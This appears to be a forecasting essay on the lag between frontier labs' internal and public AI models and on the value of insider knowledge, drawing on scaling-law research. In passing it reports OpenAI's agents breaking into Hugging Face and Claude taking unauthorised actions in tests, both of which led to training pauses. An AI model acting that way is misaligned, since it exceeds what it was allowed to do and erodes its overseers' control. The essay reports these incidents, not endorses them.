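Competition limits how long a company can profitably hold a model back. If a rival is three months behind and the company waits four, the rival will release an equally good model first. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary on Anthropic, quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that by holding Mythos back from February to June, the company probably gave up "a significant chunk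 of a several-month model lead".

Revenue pushes in the same direction. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* asks how AI companies could keep their revenue growing exponentially without releasing better models. One answer in the discussion is that they could sell smaller models trained on the outputs of their best one, as well as further fine-tuned versions of old models. Customers would still see improvement, but would no longer get the largest model from the newest pretraining run.

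Leaks and early publications also shorten the lead, by telling outsiders about a model they can't yet use. News of OpenAI's Q* project reached the press within months at most, long before o1 was released. The system card for Mythos Preview included the model's scores and came out nine weeks before the general release of Fable 5, so a forecaster who read it had a good idea of what Fable 5 could do.

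On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's own measurements of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, while acknowledging that they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test text and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's graph as showing a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model.

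Outsiders therefore have direct evidence that a better pretrained model exists and a rough idea of how much better it is, but they don't learn what it can do. Thezvi points out that the same graph shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although post-training made GPT-5.2 far more capable. He also warns that losses from models with different tokenizers are hard to compare, and OpenAI admits that its held-out text sample is small.

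Pachocki says it wasn't obvious in advance, even within OpenAI, which abilities would appear at which level of loss. OpenAI had given its models open mathematical problems for over a year, but the groundbreaking results began only after an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Answers to long-standing questions then appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Staff knew about these results before the public because they had the model and had tried it, not because they had forecast them.

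### What keeps a model inside

Safety work is the best-documented cause of delay. Mythos Preview was one case at Anthropic, and Tech Trenches reports that the company is also holding back some newer models until it has better classifiers for detecting attempts at misuse.

Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They say both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. One option under discussion is to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

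This is good evidence that the debate exists, but weaker evidence about the size of the gap, because "far more powerful" comes without scores and mostly from people who are worried. Public results support their claim to some extent. For instance, a mathematician at Anthropic has presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with an unreleased research version of Claude. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the communities behind the proof-checking software Lean and its library Mathlib said they had formally verified the proof.

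Governments can add to the delay. *Model access for third-parties* predicts that they will make releases increasingly difficult, partly out of concern for security and national competitiveness, and that slower vetting will outweigh any time companies save by automating their own tests. A commenter on the post suggests that outside researchers may now need government approval to use unreleased models.

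The cost of serving a model can also delay its release, though companies seldom disclose that cost. A very large model can be worth running for a few hundred researchers but too expensive to serve to millions of customers. The company may then train a cheaper model with similar abilities, which takes time. OpenAI's *Research* page describes GPT-6.1 Sol, released on 29 September 2026, as close to Astra in coding and professional work at a fifth of the price.

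Delaney and Acharya expect a model's usefulness in a company's own research to become the strongest reason to delay its release. A model that can do the work of software engineers and researchers speeds up the development of the next one, and selling access to it would give rivals the same help. When they wrote in August 2025, Google already had an internal coding assistant trained on its own data. Their argument works best for a company with a large lead, since a company whose rivals will have a similar model in two months would lose two months of sales for little benefit.

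After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Safety and security research can start once the company confirms that the model is safe to use internally. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait about 60 to 90 days. If the wait began at the end of training, a company that released a model after four weeks would let customers use it for AI research a month or two before its own capability researchers could.

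### The pauses of 2026

A pause lengthens the lead only if it falls between finishing a model and releasing it. Suppose a company plans to finish a model in March and release it in May. If it starts training six weeks late, both dates move and the lead is still two months. If it finishes on time but holds the release for six weeks, the lead grows to three and a half months. Both kinds of pause happened in 2026.

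After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it isolated its training systems and expanded monitoring. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls but held back larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra, restarting the main one on 28 August. These pauses delayed better models for OpenAI's staff as well as for the public. The two-week stop lengthened the time OpenAI had Astra before the public did only if staff already had a strong checkpoint, which is likely but unconfirmed.

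OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, when that model was already in testing. Both decisions lengthened the time OpenAI had the models before the public did. Exame reports that OpenAI wanted more time to meet its safety criteria, and that a document OpenAI published on 18 November also mentions pauses in internal training.

Meanwhile, OpenAI kept releasing other models: GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November. These releases made it hard to tell from release dates alone that anything had been held back.

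Anthropic paused some training in the summer after Claude took unauthorised actions in tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that they had to meet set criteria before returning to their old jobs. On 30 November, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that companies need to slow down enough to develop AI safely. Anthropic has moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January and will wait longer if its safeguards aren't ready by then.

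At the current rate, ECI rises by less than two points in six weeks. The delay also postponed Anthropic's internal access to the model as much as its public release, so it gave staff no extra private knowledge of the model's abilities. But staff did know when training would start, while an outsider who expected it to begin in November would have forecast the release about six weeks too early.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training begins. But Anthropic had also told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something on its schedule.

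### Whether the gap is growing

Buck Shlegeris thinks the gap between internal and public models has shrunk. GPT-4's seven months are counted from the end of pretraining and Astra's four weeks from a late round of tests, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Anthropic's Model 2 was still unreleased on 5 November, more than three months after its training ended, which is about the middle of the range for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The dates in the table are consistent with shorter leads than in GPT-4's time, but too few of them share a starting point to establish a trend.

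A shorter lead can now contain as much progress as a longer one did before. Before reasoning models, scores rose by about 6 ECI points a year, so GPT-4's seven-month lead covered 3.5 points of progress. Scores now rise by 14 points a year, so the same progress takes three months. Time horizons have also sped up, from doubling every seven months to doubling about every four. Mythos Preview's 15-week lead therefore contained about as much progress as GPT-4's seven months, slightly more in ECI points and slightly less in time horizon.

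*Model access for third-parties* takes this reasoning further. It expects public models to lag the best internal ones by three to six months, and uses a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures to estimate how much difference that would make. The figures show how many times faster AI makes software research:

| Date in the scenario | Newest internal model | Model from 3 months earlier | Model from 6 months earlier |
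|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | about 2 | about 1.5 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

In the scenario, a three-month lag leaves outsiders working at about 70% of the insiders' speed in June 2028, but at only 5% in May 2029. According to the post, the table probably overstates the gap, because outsiders work on problems where AI helps less than it does in software. The scenario is speculative, and its dates could easily be wrong by years. But the mechanism is sound, because a fixed lag covers more progress as progress speeds up.

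The post also says Mythos-level models could plausibly be the last that anyone can buy. When a commenter objected that the companies need the revenue, the author put the chance at "maybe 10%". Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November and GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later, which counts against that scenario for now.

The case that the gap is growing is stronger for capability than for time. Delaney and Acharya were mainly describing incentives when they predicted a wider gap in 2025. The employees' accounts in Mills suggest that the gap may now be widening, but more for safety reasons than to protect a research advantage.

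### A release with parts missing

Staff can also know more about a released model than the public does. OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, so outsiders who bought access to the model couldn't measure them. Commenters on *Model access for third-parties* say Fable's safeguards also blocked a broad range of legitimate safety research. Someone from Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models, said Apollo had no access to a version without the strict filters on AI research.

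METR received a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards for its tests before release. Most outsiders, however, learn what the company knows about the abilities the safeguards block only when someone with better access publishes results.

### What companies must report about internal models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one of the few laws that cover models a company uses but hasn't released. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

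These developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and a company doesn't have to publish its detailed report on a new model until it releases the model.

Outside forecasters therefore learn very little about lead times from SB 53. A company doesn't have to publish a model's scores or the date staff started using it. Even the state could miss a short lead, since staff could start using a model four weeks before its release and both dates could fall between two quarterly summaries.

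Amodei's proposed federal law would require a risk assessment before a company starts training a new frontier model and another before it uses the model internally. Regulators could block either step. Independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, and Amodei says Anthropic has already begun working with some. The evaluators would see an unreleased model's results at about the same time as staff, but the public would see them early only if the evaluators were free to publish.

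## How much inside knowledge improves on a forecast from public data

Outsiders can forecast AI capabilities from thousands of public benchmark scores, along with release dates and rough estimates of training compute. Lab employees have the same data, so the value of their private information depends on how much it improves a forecast made from public data.

### Predicting one score from others

Researchers normally derive scaling laws by training a series of models with one recipe, which few outsiders can afford. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead used 77 public models from 21 families. These families differ widely in how capable their models are for the same compute, so compute alone predicts their scores poorly. But a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. The team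 therefore condensed each model's scores on eight standard benchmarks into three weighted sums, chosen to preserve as much of the variation between models as possible. These captured about 97% of the variation, and the first, a kind of general ability, captured nearly 80% alone.

Their law has two parts:

S = θ log C + ν

accuracy = σ(β·S + α)

S stands for the three ability numbers, C is training compute, and σ is the usual S-shaped curve. Each family has its own θ and ν, which describe how efficiently it turns compute into ability. The constants β and α are specific to the task and the same for every family. A forecaster who knows a model's S can use the second line without knowing the model's training compute, so the method also works for closed models such as GPT-4.

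The team fitted the law to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and tested it on 30 larger ones, the largest of which used 75 times as much compute. The law predicted performance well on tasks that other researchers had called emergent, such as unscrambling words, and did much better than a curve based on compute. It also predicted GPT-4's results on two sets of agent tasks from those of much weaker models.

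In May 2024 Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas and committed to checking them on future models. Four months later they tested them on 20 new models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and found that the predictions still held. No leading developer appears to have published a registered prediction of this kind. The check covered only models released up to 1 September 2024, eleven days before OpenAI announced o1, so it didn't test the method on reasoning models.

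The method also needs a new model's scores on the standard benchmarks before it can predict anything else about that model, so it only works on models that already exist. Company staff can use it on an early checkpoint, while outsiders usually have to wait for a release.

Sometimes a company publishes enough internal data for outsiders to forecast from it. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant read Claude models' ECI scores off a plot in Anthropic's system cards and compared them with METR's time horizons. A straight line between the score and the logarithm of the horizon fitted almost perfectly. Extending it gave a horizon of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released. METR's longest task at the time was 30 hours, and few were longer than 16 hours, so its tests couldn't properly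 check either figure. The consultant also forecast that the two models would complete tasks of 2.6 and 5.5 hours, respectively, 80% of the time, and METR could measure horizons of that length.

### Predicting from compute or a release date

To forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, outsiders need an input they can estimate in advance, such as training compute. David Owen used compute in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) to model results on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Owen could predict the total score but not the scores on individual tasks.

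Pimpale and colleagues compared compute with an even simpler input, the release date. They either predicted the benchmark score directly or first predicted a general measure of ability and converted that into a score. One such measure was the first of Ruan's ability numbers. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The team sorted 38 models by date, fitted each method to the earlier ones, and predicted the best scores in the next group. The table gives the typical error over six benchmarks, in percentage points:

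| Method | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through general ability | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods used only the date, which reflects both growing compute and improving recipes. This suggests that a leaked compute figure would not greatly improve a forecast. But the tests included few record-setting models, and some test periods lasted only two months, so the exact ranking of the methods is unreliable.

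The team then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast how well AI agents would do in January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, it forecast 54% with a simple agent program and 87% with the best public software. That 33-point gap is much larger than the method's typical error. The software had already made a large difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored about 33% with the team's program and 62% with the best public one. A forecaster who judged a model's ability correctly could therefore still be badly wrong about its score by assuming the wrong software.

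Forecasts for harder work were much less certain. For RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, the team expected agents to match human experts around December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. It also warned that its forecasts might underestimate progress, because most of its data came from models built before the shift to reasoning models.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best score that developers can reliably reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. It fits an S-shaped curve that should lie above 98% of post-trained models' scores. At 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, the curve gives 54% on a set of hard maths problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

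To test how long such a curve stays valid, it was fitted to models from one period and checked against models from the next, usually about three months later. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. A model can lie anywhere below the curve, so this result doesn't mean that the curve predicts scores to within two points. The test covered only amounts of compute that the earlier models had used.

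Knowing the compute helped somewhat. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the share below the curve was off by 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

Maths was the main exception, because new models kept scoring above the old curve. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach rose from 3% to 94% between the start and end of their data. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Public data can show that such a change is under way, but a curve fitted before the change began would not predict it. An employee whose company had developed the new training methods could have expected the change in maths earlier.

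### Extending the public trend

Outsiders can also skip compute and simply extend the ECI. Here is a rough test using the scores that Epoch AI published in spring 2026. Suppose someone wanted to forecast the best score in late April 2026 using only GPT-5, released the previous August, and one earlier model:

| Earlier model | Points a year | Forecast | Actual score, GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
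| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 10.0 | 157.1 | 159.4 |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | 16.3 | 161.5 | 159.4 |

After eight and a half months, both lines miss by just over two points, in opposite directions. The longer history includes the slow years before reasoning models, and the shorter one gives too much weight to the jump that followed. Epoch's refits could shift these scores a little, and two models are weak evidence for a trend. But even this crude method missed by no more than about two months of progress, so a rival forecast could improve on it only slightly over such a short period.

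Time horizons are harder to extrapolate because they grow exponentially. A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, compared with 16-fold if it doubles every three months and about fivefold if it doubles every five. A forecaster who is wrong by a month about the doubling time will be wrong by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2 after a year. Someone who knew the correct doubling time could do much better, but knowing only the current model's exact horizon would help less the further ahead they looked.

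### The 2.5-month estimate

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has tried to quantify the value of inside knowledge. In his post with Anders, he compares knowing now what he would otherwise know n months from now with working at a frontier company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and having access to its private information. His median guess is that the two would be equally valuable to him at n = 2.5 months.

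He is asking what he could learn that would help make AI go well, a broader question than when AI will reach some level of capability. He puts the most weight on knowledge of safety work: how companies train their models to behave, what problems they find, and how staff respond to evidence of misalignment. He ranks the capabilities of unreleased models second, and new algorithms and architectures last. An employee might learn a lot about safety training without getting any better at forecasting capabilities. People who quote the figure as "insiders are 2.5 months ahead on AI timelines" are therefore misusing it, because he didn't estimate a lead in forecasting timelines.

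The figure is also specific to Shlegeris, who often talks to company researchers and hears rumours, so a job at a company would teach him less than it would teach most people. He assumes that a technical employee learns more than half of what the chief executive knows and Shlegeris doesn't, but not everything, because companies restrict some information internally. In informal conversations with company staff, he found that their median view was similar to his own. He says he isn't very sure of this result and would like someone to do a proper survey.

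At 14 ECI points a year, 2.5 months corresponds to 2.9 points. This helps gauge the size of the claim, but his crystal ball would show public news from every company, while a job would reveal private news from only one. Both could be equally valuable to him yet improve very different forecasts.

One reader who replied to the post argued that passive access to a company's information is worth less than the ability to run experiments, a difference the post left out. This is a serious omission for capability forecasts, because an employee who doubts a scaling curve can ask for another run, which someone with only leaked results can't do. The same reader pointed out that working at a company can make people worse at understanding the field. Employees who are sure they know the secret to a capability may dismiss outside research on it, much as established firms often know about a new competitor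 but think it irrelevant.

Another reader asked why companies guard their methods for shaping a model's character, one of Shlegeris's main examples of private knowledge. Someone replied that much of this work is fairly open. If so, his estimate of 2.5 months may be too high for the category he considers most important, though the first objection suggests it is too low. Neither objection included a number, so the estimate is still one well-informed person's guess.

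### What open-weight models reveal about secrets

Shlegeris bases part of his case for a small number on open-weight models. Their developers have less compute and worse data than the leading companies, he argues, yet their models aren't far behind. If the leading companies had many important secret methods, the gap should be larger.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the record-holding model was not clearly better. The lag between the two dates averaged four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

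The four-month figure understates the lag because Epoch counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older record-holder in at least 5% of recalculations with resampled benchmark results. If the open model's actual score must be higher, the lag grows to six months. The average difference in ECI was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the current rate, which is closer to the six-month figure. Epoch adds that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and that closed companies don't always release their best models, so both figures may be too low.

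Even if the lag were exactly four months, it wouldn't show that outsiders had discovered the leaders' methods. Buck and Anders acknowledge that developers probably train open models partly on the outputs of closed ones (distillation). A student model can learn to give better answers without its developer knowing how the teacher learned to produce them. Suppose a company uses a secret method to gain 10 points, and an open developer recovers 7 of them by training on the released model's answers. The gap shrinks to 3 points, but the open developer still doesn't have the method, so it couldn't use it to surpass the teacher or forecast how much further it would take the company.

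Some methods do spread, however. DeepSeek's account of R1's training, published about four months after OpenAI announced o1, let outsiders study the method. This supports Shlegeris's view that important secrets don't last long, but it is a single case. The delay was also longer than 2.5 months, and OpenAI's staff had known about the method well before the announcement.

One person who replied to the post agreed that companies have few secret methods and attributed most of their lead over open models to compute, but disputed that the gap is small. They argued that open developers concentrate on coding and agent tasks and may be less careful to keep test questions out of their training data, which would make the ECI a poor measure of how far behind they are on other tasks. The open-weight lag is therefore decent evidence that companies can't keep a lead in benchmark scores for long, but much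 weaker evidence that their staff know little of value about what comes next.

### Knowing the level or knowing the rate

Private information can show that models are already more capable than the public thinks, or that they are improving faster. Suppose a goal is 60 ECI points above the best public model. At 14 points a year, reaching it takes 60/14 = 4.3 years. If an employee learns that unreleased models are already 3 points ahead, 57 points remain and the estimate falls to 4.1 years. If the employee instead learns that progress will continue at 20 points a year, the estimate falls from 4.3 to 3.0 years.

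The comparison changes for goals that are closer:

| Distance to the goal | Public forecast | Unreleased models 3 points ahead | Progress of 20 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4 months | 2 months | 3 months |
| 10 points | 9 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 60 points | 51 months | 49 months | 36 months |

Knowing the level of unreleased models helps more than knowing the rate of progress when a goal is less than 10 points away, but helps less when the goal is further off. For the 60-point goal, unreleased models would have to be 18 points ahead, which is more than 15 months of progress, to shorten the forecast as much as the faster rate does.

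Learning of a 3-point lead may not change an outsider's forecast. Outsiders know that companies test models before releasing them, so they can already include a typical lead in their forecasts. Only an unusually large or small lead should change a forecast that does this. The calculation also gives the date when a suitable model first exists, and the company may hold the model back from the public for months after that.

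Scaling experiments mostly help a company estimate the level of capability, for both its current model and its next one. They also indicate part of the rate of progress, because they measure how much a fixed recipe improves with more compute. But that rate also depends on how quickly the company adds compute and finds better methods, which small runs can't show.

Suppose a company concludes from small runs of a new method that it will gain 20 points over the next year. Nobody knows what will follow, so staff assume that progress will then return to 14 points a year. The remaining 40 points would take another 2.9 years, for a total of 3.9 years, about five months less than the public forecast. Learning that unreleased models were 6 points ahead would have shortened the forecast by the same amount. A faster rate that lasts for only one generation of models therefore changes a long-range forecast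 little more than a somewhat larger lead would.

Some private evidence about the rate of progress doesn't come from scaling experiments. For instance, METR based its estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic on finished models' scores. An employee could see such a speed-up sooner than the public, but would still have to judge whether it would continue, just as an outsider must with a public trend.

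### Failed experiments and other companies' models

Insiders' biggest advantage in forecasting is probably that they know about failed experiments, which companies seldom publish. Bad news shifts a long-range forecast more than equally large good news. Suppose a model needs to gain 60 points to reach a goal, and forecasters expect it to gain 14 points a year. If staff learned that progress would slow to 8 points a year, the forecast date would move back by 3.2 years. If they learned that it would speed up by the same amount, to 20 points a year, the date would move forward by only 1.3 years.

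OpenAI staff may have had this kind of knowledge when they learned early about the limits of scaling up reinforcement learning for agents. But a failed experiment can mislead the people who ran it, for example if they tuned it badly. Another company might make the same method work, or make equal progress without it.

Inside knowledge can also improve a forecast considerably when it includes early results from new methods, such as those OpenAI's staff had for o1. Outsiders could not have gotten the same information from statistical analysis of older public models. Such results are rare, however, and an employee who joins a frontier company in an ordinary year might learn its release schedule and its next model's scores without seeing anything comparable.

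Outsiders' best argument is that the public record covers every company. Employees can read it too, but their private information covers only their own company. In Epoch AI's scores, the lead passed from Google's Gemini 3 Pro to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025. Google took it back with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026, and OpenAI regained it with GPT-5.4 Pro two weeks later. Some of these differences were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, but anyone forecasting the best available model still had to consider both companies. Staff at either one could have known about their own releases in advance but would have had to guess the other's, and Anthropic's staff would have had to guess both.
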